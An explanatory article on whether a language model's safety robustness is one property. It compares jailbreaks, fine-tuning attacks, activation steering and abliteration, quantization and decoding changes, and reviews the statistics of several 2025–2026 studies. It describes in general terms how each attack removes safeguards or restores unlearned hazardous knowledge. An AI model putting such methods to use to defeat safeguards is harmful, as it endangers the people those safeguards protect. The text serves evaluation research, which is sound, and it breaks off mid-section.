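# Is a language model's robustness one property or many? How resistance to prompts, fine-tuning, steering, quantization and decoding changes is related

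## Five ways to attack a model, and what it would mean for them to test one property

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, of which there are usually billions, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes afresh for each text. Before releasing a chat model, a company normally adds safety training so that the model refuses requests for help with, say, a poisoning. People have got safety-trained models to comply anyway by rewording the request, training the model a little further, editing its activations, storing its weights less precisely, or changing the rules for sampling its output. Robustness is how well the safeguards hold up under such changes. Researchers mostly study one change at a time, which makes it easy to call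 a model "robust" without saying against what. Whether that shorthand does any harm depends on how the different kinds of robustness are related.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves its knowledge in place. The usual methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026). Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. A model that has truly unlearned how to culture a pathogen cannot explain how to do it, even if it does not refuse. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for models with public weights, calls such safeguards "ignorance-based".

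Refusal and unlearning need different yardsticks. For unlearning, evaluators set the model an exam on the forbidden subject and count the correct answers. For refusal, they put a list of harmful requests to the model and have a judge, often another language model, mark each reply. This gives the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests that got an unsafe answer ÷ harmful requests asked

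*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses this definition and treats the rate for a safety-trained model as about zero before any attack. Hossain and colleagues prefer the StrongREJECT score, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, so a model that agrees to a request and then rambles scores low.

### The surfaces and who can reach them

An attack surface is a part of the system that an attacker can change. Anyone with a chat window can reach the prompt. A prompt attack, or jailbreak, is an input written or searched for to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks that people write by hand (role-play is a famous example), those that an optimization program finds, and those that unfold over several turns of conversation. Jailbreaks nearly always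 involve an adversary, because a working one takes some effort to compose. Nobody can test this surface exhaustively, since there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The worst behavior that an evaluator finds by prompting is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behavior possible. This is one practical reason to study the other surfaces, because if they test the same property, an evaluator could learn something about undiscovered prompts by attacking the weights.

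A fine-tuning attack changes a model's weights through further training that removes its safeguards. Whoever holds the weights can carry it out, which for an open-weight model means anyone with suitable hardware. Customers of a vendor's fine-tuning service can do it without holding the weights, though the vendor screens their data. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

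Fine-tuning can do this damage without an adversary. A firm that trains a model on its own harmless documents may remove the model's refusals without noticing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that attack success rose sharply after training on harmless data, sometimes peaking after only 100 examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* observes that filters for toxic training data offer little protection in such cases, because the data contain nothing toxic. Hossain and colleagues therefore distinguish accidental from malicious tampering, where "tampering" means any attack that changes weights or activations and not only the input.

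Activation steering shifts a model's activations while it runs, usually along one chosen direction, without changing the weights. The obvious target is the refusal direction, which separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. Removing this direction, either at run time or permanently in the weights, is called abliteration. Steering requires control over the running model, so in practice only the vendor and people who have the weights can do it.

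Steering also has innocent uses, such as making a model more obliging, but these can raise the risk of jailbreaks, as *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) steered models toward a range of behaviors and measured the effect on attack success. On plain harmful requests, the success rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. When the request was wrapped in a jailbreak template, increases of more than 30 points were common for some behaviors. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) similarly found that steered models stayed safe on ordinary harmful requests but became less resistant to jailbreaks. Testing each surface separately would miss this, because the damage appears when a change on one surface is combined with an attack on another.

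Quantization reduces the numerical precision of a model's weights. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding to 8 or 4 bits saves memory. At 4 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model shrink from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. The vendor, a hosting company or a hobbyist may do the rounding, and hardly any of them mean harm, but the small changes to the weights can still weaken safeguards. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, quantized the small open model Qwen3-4B and found that some safeguards weakened while truthfulness scores stayed fairly steady. They also describe earlier work in which an adversary prepares a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) groups ordinary quantization with other undirected disturbances, including hardware faults and random noise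 in weights or activations.

The last attack changes the decoding settings, which determine how the model's scores for each possible next token become a choice. With temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In a related method called prefill, the user writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Most people who adjust temperature want more variety or more consistency and are not thinking about safety.

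Vendors have been removing these controls. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k has returned an error since Claude Opus 4.7, and that prefill also returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise rules out prefill and tells developers to omit the sampling settings. Moonshot AI fixes temperature and top-p in its Kimi K2.6 interface. These restrictions don't apply to anyone running downloaded weights, and a chat user with no settings to adjust can still get a new sample by asking the same question again.

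Access is therefore nested. Someone who holds the weights can use all five kinds of attack. A fine-tuning customer can write prompts, influence the weights to some extent, and change whatever decoding settings the vendor exposes. A chat user can only write prompts and repeat them. If a vendor keeps its weights secret, outsiders can't change the model's activations or precision unless someone steals the weights, but the vendor may well quantize the model to save money.

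### Three claims in one phrase

"Robustness is one property" could mean that models rank similarly across attacks, so that those which best resist prompt attacks also best resist fine-tuning, steering and the rest. Correlations across models are evidence for or against this claim.

It could instead be a claim that the attacks succeed because they disable the same thing inside the model. To check that, researchers have to look at the mechanism, for instance by testing whether a jailbreak and a fine-tuning run both weaken the model's response along the refusal direction.

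It could also be a claim about level, that a model which is safe against one kind of attack is safe against the others. This can fail badly. In *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had an attack success rate of 5 percent under one automated prompt attack and 95 percent under steering.

None of these claims implies another. If two attacks exploit the same weakness and every model has it to the same degree, there is a common cause but no correlation, because nothing varies between models. If a careful developer builds two unrelated defenses and a careless one builds neither, their models will rank the same way under both attacks without any common cause inside the models. In either case, the levels of robustness to the two attacks can match or differ. The level claim, unlike the ranking claim, can also hold in only one direction. Surviving a severe attack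 might be good evidence that a model will survive a mild one, even though surviving the mild attack is almost no evidence about the severe one.

Which claim matters depends on what it is used for. A company choosing between two models needs only a consistent ranking across attacks. An engineer who wants one repair to cover several attacks needs the weaknesses to share a cause. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how robust it is to each attack, which a correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

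### Five models, three surfaces

An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose an evaluator attacks five models on three surfaces and records these attack success rates.

| Model | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 82% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 84% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 86% | 20% |
| E | 50% | 88% | 30% |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. Its numerator is found by multiplying each model's distances from the two column averages and adding up the products. Its denominator is the square root of the two columns' sums of squared distances multiplied together. For prompts the distances are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and for steering they are 20, −20, 10, −10 and 0. The products add up to −300 and the squares to 1,000 in each column, so r = −300/1,000 = −0.3. For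 prompts and fine-tuning r is 1.0, since every ten-point step in one column goes with a two-point step in the other. Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, applies the same formula to the models' positions from first to fifth, so it measures how consistently two columns order the models, even if the scores don't follow a straight line. In this example it gives the same values.

For prompts and fine-tuning, the ranking claim holds perfectly but the level claim is false. Model A, the best of the five, resists nine in ten prompt attacks but only two in ten fine-tuning attacks.

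With more than two columns, researchers often use principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted combination of the attack results, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. If the evaluator first rescales the columns to equal variance, which amounts to analyzing the correlation matrix, the first component explains about 72 percent of the variance. This is not strong evidence for a general robustness trait, because the 72 percent is an average over three uneven figures. The component captures about 95 percent of the variance in the prompt results, 95 percent in fine-tuning and 26 percent in steering. Its weights are 0.66, 0.66 and −0.34. Because steering has the opposite sign, the models that score worst on this supposed trait are, if anything, slightly harder to steer.

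The percentage also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. If the evaluator adds two more prompt attacks that rank the models the same way as the existing one, the first component rises to 82 percent of the variance, even though the steering results are unchanged. If the evaluator skips the rescaling, fine-tuning has little effect on the analysis, because its variance is 10, compared with 250 for each of the other two columns. The first component then explains 65 percent of the variance.

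Unlike a component, a factor is an unobserved trait that the analyst infers from the correlations between test results. The analyst assumes that each result equals the trait multiplied by a loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. In the five-model table, a trait that fully accounted for the prompt and fine-tuning results would have a loading of −0.3 on steering and would explain 0.3², or 9 percent, of the variance in steering results.

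Real data look less extreme. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated the ability of 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks, then looked for factors behind the estimates. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted badly. Three explained 77 percent, and they interpreted these as refusal strictness, truthfulness and sensitivity to harm in context. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). These benchmarks all work through the prompt, so they don't directly test robustness to changes in weights or activations, but even among these prompt-based tests, a single safety ability did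 not explain the results.

Horn's parallel analysis tests whether a first component is large enough to be meaningful by comparing it with the first component of random data of the same size. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran it on 18 models and five measures, three of them safety scores for AI agents (models that act through tools) and two of them knowledge tests. The first component explained 48.7 percent of the variance, above the threshold of about 44 percent for retaining it. But when they shuffled each column to remove any real relation between the measures, the first component still explained about 34 percent in the median shuffle. When they used ranks instead of raw scores, the unshuffled figure fell to 40.8 percent and the analysis retained no factor. They sensibly made no claim about a latent trait.

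### What distorts the figures

Results near the end of a scale leave little variance to correlate. If every model fails an attack almost completely, the small differences that remain may be chance. This is a live problem for tampering. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the worst attack on each of 21 open-weight models produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, so all 21 sit in the top quarter or so of the scale. The safe end causes the same trouble. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the results correlated at 0.50 with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Averaging over three templates spread the models out, and the correlation rose to 0.72. (Both figures adjust for general knowledge.)

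Noise in the measurements pulls correlations toward zero. The standard formula for this attenuation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variance between models that is real and not error. Go back to the five models and suppose that each rate came from 100 randomly chosen requests. Chance alone would then shift a fine-tuning rate by about 3.7 points (one standard error), more than the two points between neighboring models. The reliability of the fine-tuning column works out at roughly 0.4 and that of the prompt column at 0.9. A true correlation of 1.0 would on average show up as something like 0.6, and with only five models any single attempt could land a long way from that.

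The judges that decide whether an answer is harmful also add error. Agnihotri and colleagues gave two judges the same answers from a 4-bit model under a prompt attack. A language model trained for the job marked 46 percent of them as harmful compliance, while a simple program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" marked 80 percent. For the full-precision version of the model, the figures were 33 and 45 percent, so the gap between the two versions was more than twice as large when the simple program was the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* concludes more generally that the choice of judge affects findings about defenses as well as attacks. Benchmarks with the same aim also agree only partly. Hossain and colleagues found that rises in the StrongREJECT score after tampering correlated with rises on three other safety measures at between 0.54 and 0.71.

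The attenuation formula assumes that the errors on the two tests are independent. If the same judge scores both tests and favors some model's writing style, its errors will be correlated, and the measured correlation between the tests can be too high instead of too low. A weak correlation between surfaces may therefore be lower than the true one, but correcting it upward is justified only if we know who judged the tests.

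Related models pose a different problem because they are not independent data. Ten variants of one model carry much less information than ten models from ten developers. Che and colleagues, whose main experiment used 65 versions of a single Llama model, acknowledge this in a footnote and decline to treat their p-values as formal tests. *PhyloLM* (2024) measured how closely models are related, using a measure patterned on genetic distance, and found that relatedness could predict about 48 percent of the variance in benchmark scores.

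One remedy is to resample whole developers instead of single models when estimating uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance across 19 models from eight developers. Resampling by developer gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, so the association is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Results from small panels can be even more misleading. On their first seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between spotting harmless behavior in agents' records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

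General capability may affect several results at once. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. If weak models fail at everything, they will look safe on several tests regardless of their safeguards. The usual adjustment is a partial correlation, which correlates the parts of the scores that a measure of capability doesn't predict. Wang and colleagues used two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA, as that measure.

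Adjusting for capability seems to matter more for some tests than others. In their data, knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary tasks, at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, though the jailbreak correlation rose to +0.34 on a larger panel of 41 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures risky tendencies in agents, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Capability is therefore a weak candidate for the hidden common cause, at least of prompt resistance. But exams like MMLU do not test planning or tool use, so even after adjusting for exam scores, a model could pass AgentHarm because it is poor at both.

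## An experiment with eleven attacks on 65 versions of one model

Differences in general capability matter less if every model in a study starts out as the same one. Che and colleagues used this approach in the most direct test so far of the ranking claim. They used eight methods to train knowledge of dangerous biology out of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, producing 64 versions. They added one version that another group had published, attacked all 65 in eleven ways, and concluded that resistance to the attacks "lies on a low-dimensional robustness subspace". This means that a few numbers about each version are enough to reconstruct most of its results under all eleven attacks.

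If that held for language models in general, it would be strong evidence for something like a common trait, but the experiment's design supports a much narrower conclusion.

### Eight ways to forget and eleven to remember

The 65 models come from eight unlearning methods. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on ordinary text. Random misdirection (RMU) disturbs the activations that hazardous text produces and is meant to preserve all others. A variant, RMU+LAT, adds adversarial disturbances during training. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes the activations from hazardous text toward random noise, representation rerouting (RR) turns them in unrelated directions, and PB&J applies projections that damage them. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject. Tamper attack resistance (TAR)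 simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to make the model resist them. For each method, Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the model, at even intervals through training. The 65th model is a public release of TAR.

The main experiment measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology. The original model got 70 percent of the questions right, and random guessing would get 25 percent. An attack's success is how many percentage points it adds to an unlearned model's accuracy, so the experiment tests whether attacks bring back lost knowledge, not whether they overcome refusal.

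Five of the attacks work through the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's gradients to search for effective strings of tokens, BEAST searches for strings to which the model assigns high probability, PAIR has another language model write and revise the attack, and the researchers wrote the fifth prompt by hand. The other six tamper with the model. Two of them disturb its activations, one at the layer where tokens enter and one at a later layer. Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least. The last three are fine-tuning attacks. One, which Che and colleagues call benign, trains the model on unrelated encyclopedia text. The other two train it on biology papers, either by updating all the weights (full fine-tuning) or by training a small add-on (LoRA). The researchers count both as adversarial, although in some runs the papers contained nothing hazardous, so the distinction between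 benign and adversarial fine-tuning here depends partly on whether the training text is about biology.

Each attack also had to be universal, meaning that the same prompt or the same change to the model had to be applied to every question. An attack tailored to one question could have pushed the model toward the right answer without recovering any knowledge.

No method resisted all eleven attacks. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best checkpoint from each method and an "unlearning score", which the next part explains.

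| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
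| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Prompt attacks recovered between 1 and 14 points, and tampering recovered between 8 and 47. The ranking of the methods also changed with the type of attack. RR withstood prompt attacks better than RMU (28 percent against 34), but tampering brought RR back to 66 percent and RMU back to 57.

Fine-tuning caused most of this damage. Against six of the eight methods, a single training step was enough to raise accuracy by more than 25 points. (Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, though their list of runs includes some of 25 and 50.) TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But TAR had also badly damaged the model's ability to converse. The TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original.

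### From 715 numbers to three components

Because some methods damage the whole model, Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had lost the dangerous knowledge and little else. They scored each one as follows:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy of random guessing)

General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench (half) and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval (a quarter each). A score of 1 means that the model can only guess at questions about hazardous biology but has lost no general ability. For RR, accuracy on those questions fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96. For TAR, accuracy fell by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, so the score is 0.09.

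The analysis starts from a matrix with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. Each entry is the rise in accuracy that one attack produced in one model. Che and colleagues subtracted the averages so that the entries describe differences between models. They then multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. Principal component analysis works with squared values, so this makes each model count in proportion to its score.

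The weighting nearly excludes 17 of the 65 models. TAR's best checkpoint scores 0.09, so all nine TAR models together can't weigh more than 0.81, which is less than the single best RR checkpoint. No GradDiff model weighs more than 0.17. Giving these models little weight is defensible, since nobody would deploy a model that can't write, but TAR was the only method that made a big difference to fine-tuning resistance. With so little weight on TAR, the analysis mostly tests for a link between resisting prompts and resisting fine-tuning among models that hardly resist fine-tuning.

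Three principal components explained 89 percent of the weighted variation in attack success. The first mainly contrasted the two harmful fine-tuning attacks with the other nine attacks.

The correlations between attacks show a similar pattern. Across the 65 models, correlations among the five prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with prompt attacks and among themselves. Che and colleagues also ran a hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the attacks or groups of attacks with the most similar results until all are in one tree. Attacks that use similar algorithms mostly ended up close together, but pruning and harmless fine-tuning were grouped with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. Full and LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers were further from each other than prompt attacks were from attacks on activations.

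Deleting a few weights or training briefly on encyclopedia text affected roughly the same models as a clever prompt did, so the attacks don't divide neatly into prompts and tampering. Retraining on biology was different, and its results varied noticeably depending on whether it updated every weight or trained an add-on.

Che and colleagues interpret these patterns in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they take the small number of components as a sign that the attacks exploit "related mechanisms". In an appendix, they take the weaker correlations of tampering attacks as a sign that tampering works through different mechanisms from prompts. Their co-author Stephen Casper was more cautious in a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025), saying that the attacks "don't seem to be doing completely orthogonal or different things". The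 components don't support a much stronger claim, because attacks can rank models alike without sharing a mechanism. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that two kinds of further training and abliteration all produced near-maximal compliance with harmful requests but had different side effects on the models.

### How low is low-dimensional?

In a table of random numbers with 65 rows and 11 equally variable columns, the top three components would explain roughly 40 percent of the variance, so having few columns doesn't account for the 89 percent here. Results on some attacks clearly help predict results on others.

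Still, the leading component separates harmful fine-tuning from the other attacks. If robustness were a single trait, all the attacks would have the same sign on that component, and it would account for nearly everything except noise. Summarizing these 65 models would take at least two scores, one for harmful fine-tuning and one for most other attacks, and the disagreement between full and LoRA fine-tuning suggests that a third would be useful.

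As in the five-model example, near-duplicate attacks inflate the first component. The five prompt attacks correlate with each other at 0.78 or more. If the analyst rescales each of the eleven columns to a variance of one, the first component must therefore explain at least 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.12 of the 11 units of variance, or 37 percent, even if the six tampering attacks correlate with nothing. With only one prompt attack and no correlation among the seven remaining attacks, the largest component would explain one unit in seven, or 14 percent.

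Che and colleagues don't mention rescaling each attack's scores. If they didn't, the prompt attacks may have counted for less than the tampering attacks, because prompt attacks typically recovered only a few points from the best checkpoints. An attack whose scores vary so little could be quite independent of the others and still fit within the 11 percent of variance that the three components leave unexplained.

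A more serious problem is that the 65 models come from about nine training runs. Neighboring checkpoints differ only by a little more of the same training, so they will respond similarly to most attacks, and results will tend to change gradually over a run. Data from a few such runs will look low-dimensional almost regardless of what the attacks do. With only nine independent rows, even random numbers would put a little over 70 percent of the variance into three components, which makes 89 percent much less striking.

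How far unlearning has progressed at a checkpoint also limits how much any attack can raise its exam score. An early checkpoint that still gets 60 percent has only about ten points to regain, while a late one at 26 percent has more than 40. Some of the shared variation may therefore reflect how much the model had forgotten rather than how firmly it had forgotten it. The weighting reduces this effect because early checkpoints have low unlearning scores, but it can't remove it.

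All the models descend from one 8-billion-parameter base, which Che and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation. Models from different developers vary in architecture, training data and the kind of safety training they received. We can't tell from one model family whether those differences would add components or, if some developers are more careful than others, strengthen the correlations.

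### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Che and colleagues also wanted to know whether tampering with a model can reveal how much damage undiscovered prompts could do. They used their own prompt attacks as stand-ins for undiscovered ones.

The study's clearest result is that harmful fine-tuning usually succeeds at least as well as prompt attacks. For each model, the study compared the more successful of the two fine-tuning attacks with the most successful of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models. The study also tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how this attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. These results are why some researchers propose fine-tuning as a cautious bound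 in arguments that a model is safe.

However, the tampering attacks that were useful for ranking models, because their results tracked prompt results across models, were the milder ones: the two attacks on activations, pruning, and harmless fine-tuning. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning clearly correlated with the institute's attack. Pruning is therefore a better way to compare how easily two models can be broken by prompting, while fine-tuning on the dangerous subject is better for a pessimistic estimate of a single model. Casper draws the same distinction in his talk, recommending pruning as a "quantitative proxy" and fine-tuning for conservative estimates.

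Che and colleagues tested whether tampering attacks add anything to what prompt attacks already reveal. They fitted linear regressions that predict a model's worst result under any prompt attack from its results under a few selected attacks. They tested the predictions on held-out checkpoints, leaving out all those from one unlearning method at a time, which is the right way to treat related models. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the predictors were all prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Squared, these correlations correspond to 59 and 69 percent of the variance.

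Part of that gain comes from how the comparison is set up. By this stage there were six prompt attacks, including the institute's, and the procedure set one aside at a time, leaving five. Four predictors can be chosen from those five in five ways. Adding six tampering attacks raises the number of sets to 330, including the original five. Che and colleagues compare the best set from each pool, and the best of the 330 can't be worse than the best of the original five. They also point out that the five most accurate sets of three attacks all contain at least one tampering attack. But 200 of the 220 possible sets of three do, so five sets drawn at random would all contain one about 62 percent of the time.

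Che and colleagues argue that their test, if anything, understates how much tampering attacks help predict the results of prompt attacks. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlated at 0.88, so results from one largely predict results from the other. A new attack might resemble the existing ones much less, and tampering results would then help more. That's plausible, but this data can't show how much more. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of average prompt attack results, as opposed to the worst.

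Tampering results were also mostly poor predictors of performance on a second biology test. Scores on UK AISI's own test of dangerous biology skills correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. Che and colleagues removed the part of the UK AISI scores that WMDP-Bio accuracy explains and checked whether tampering results could predict the rest. The correlations were weak except for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks on the same task, but not necessarily about new tasks. This is evidence against resistance being a general property of a model, since a general property should carry over from one biology test to another.

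### Nine models that refuse

A smaller experiment in the same study tested refusal instead of unlearning, using nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the original, seven that various developers had trained further to refuse harmful requests, and one "uncensored" version trained to comply with them. Che and colleagues used the same eleven kinds of attack and measured how much the StrongREJECT score rose.

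Three components explained 96 percent of the variation, and this time all eleven attacks had the same sign on the first one. That looks more like a general trait than anything in the unlearning data. But a table of nine rows has at most eight components once the average is subtracted, and three would explain about 70 percent of the variation even if the numbers were random. The uncensored model also has an outsized influence. It complies before anyone attacks it, so no attack can raise its score by much. With only nine models, its small increases under all eleven attacks are enough to make the attacks' results more correlated.

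Harmful fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models, all except the uncensored one. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt results, but they could easily have missed a moderate one, because with nine models a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual 5 percent significance test.

They also tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Its success correlated well with that of tampering attacks. It's odd that tampering would correlate with this more sophisticated attack and not with simpler single prompts, but with so few models, the correlation deserves no more confidence than the earlier lack of one. Tampering did not generally outperform Cascade. The 64-out-of-65 result therefore depends on which prompt attacks the evaluator has, since a strong enough one can do better than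 a short fine-tuning run.

### The surfaces nobody has put together

The eleven attacks cover prompts, weights and activations but not quantization or decoding settings, so the study doesn't show where either would fall in its low-dimensional space. Che and colleagues cite earlier evidence that quantization can undo unlearning, but didn't test it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all five kinds of attack on the same set of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls evaluations a "patchwork" and says that no testing framework comes close to covering every known way of tampering with a model. It lists quantization among the changes that researchers have not yet studied adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. These gaps are in tampering research, which does not include attacks through prompts or decoding.

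Several studies combine two or three surfaces. The most systematic, *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), ran 40 attacks on each of five open models and collected 192,500 judged results. The attacks included many kinds of prompt, poisoned documents and memories, and hidden triggers planted in the weights. The average success rate ranged from 18 percent for GPT-OSS-20B to 49 percent for a small DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-20B did worst against poisoned documents and memories, while three of the others did worst against requests that the attacker had reworded or made more persuasive. But Guo and colleagues kept every model at its original precision and did not vary the decoding settings.

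Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven models against three prompt attacks while changing the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model. An ordinary personality description in Llama-2-7B's system prompt raised the same attack's success rate from 2 to 58 percent. They varied the temperature in a separate test but did not vary numerical precision. *Q-resafe* (2025) combined fine-tuning with quantization. *Aligned but Fragile* compared quantization with random noise in weights and activations, but only on two models, and a correlation across two models can only be +1 or −1.

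*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model that resists one kind of attack also resists another. Its safety-trained checkpoints withstood abliteration, whereas an ordinary Llama 3 8B model's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.76 under the same attack. But fine-tuning removed the checkpoints' safeguards, even when the data was harmless.

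The table also includes two studies from the previous section. One tested steering combined with jailbreak templates on six models, and the other, by Hossain and colleagues, compared fine-tuning and embedding attacks on 21 models.

| Study | Prompts | Weights | Activations | Precision | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Guo and colleagues | yes | planted triggers | no | no | no |
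| Park and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | temperature |
| *Q-resafe* | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| *Aligned but Fragile* | no | random noise | random noise | yes | no |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | direct requests | yes | abliteration | no | no |
| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Hossain and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no | no |

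These studies can't simply be combined, because they use different models, judges and definitions of success. Calculating a correlation between two surfaces requires results on both for the same models.

The computing required explains some of the gap. Hossain and colleagues report that one run of their embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack, and every extra surface multiplies the number of runs. Quantization and decoding, however, are among the changes that take the least computing to test. The 64 checkpoints that Che and colleagues trained are free to download from the LLM GAT page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Another group could quantize them all and add a twelfth column to the matrix.

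Measuring resistance to decoding changes would require a different test. Raising the temperature never changes which answer is most likely, so it doesn't affect the score when the evaluator takes the model's top choice, as is common with multiple-choice tests. The refusal experiment would suit decoding changes better because the model writes out its answers, but it would need many more than nine models.

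## Whether resistance to prompt attacks is itself one property

When Che and colleagues attacked 65 versions of one Llama model, the results of their prompt attacks had correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The correlations might be much lower across models from different developers. This is easiest to test with prompts, because a researcher only needs to be able to send a model text, and several groups have now compared dozens of unrelated models. If resistance to prompts is several properties, robustness as a whole can't be one property.

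### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents turn published descriptions of 30 jailbreaks into working code. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the originally reported rates by 5.7 percentage points on average, and were higher about as often as they were lower. Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models from four developers, using the same list of harmful requests (AdvBench) and the same judge (GPT-4o) throughout.

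The attacks' success rates varied widely between models. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the attacks succeeded 78.8 percent of the time on average, and every attack succeeded at least half the time. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average was 9.1 percent and 15 attacks never worked, but one succeeded 82 percent of the time and another 51 percent. Against GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5 percent, and the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0 (for six attacks) to 94 percent.

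Fang and colleagues conclude that a single robustness score can hide large weaknesses. They are right about levels of resistance, but uneven results don't by themselves show that there are several kinds of resistance. Some attacks are stronger than others, so a model with a high level of one general resistance could still fail against the strongest.

Item response theory, which exam designers use to score tests, offers a way to tell the two situations apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied its two-parameter model to safety tests:

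probability of a safe response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

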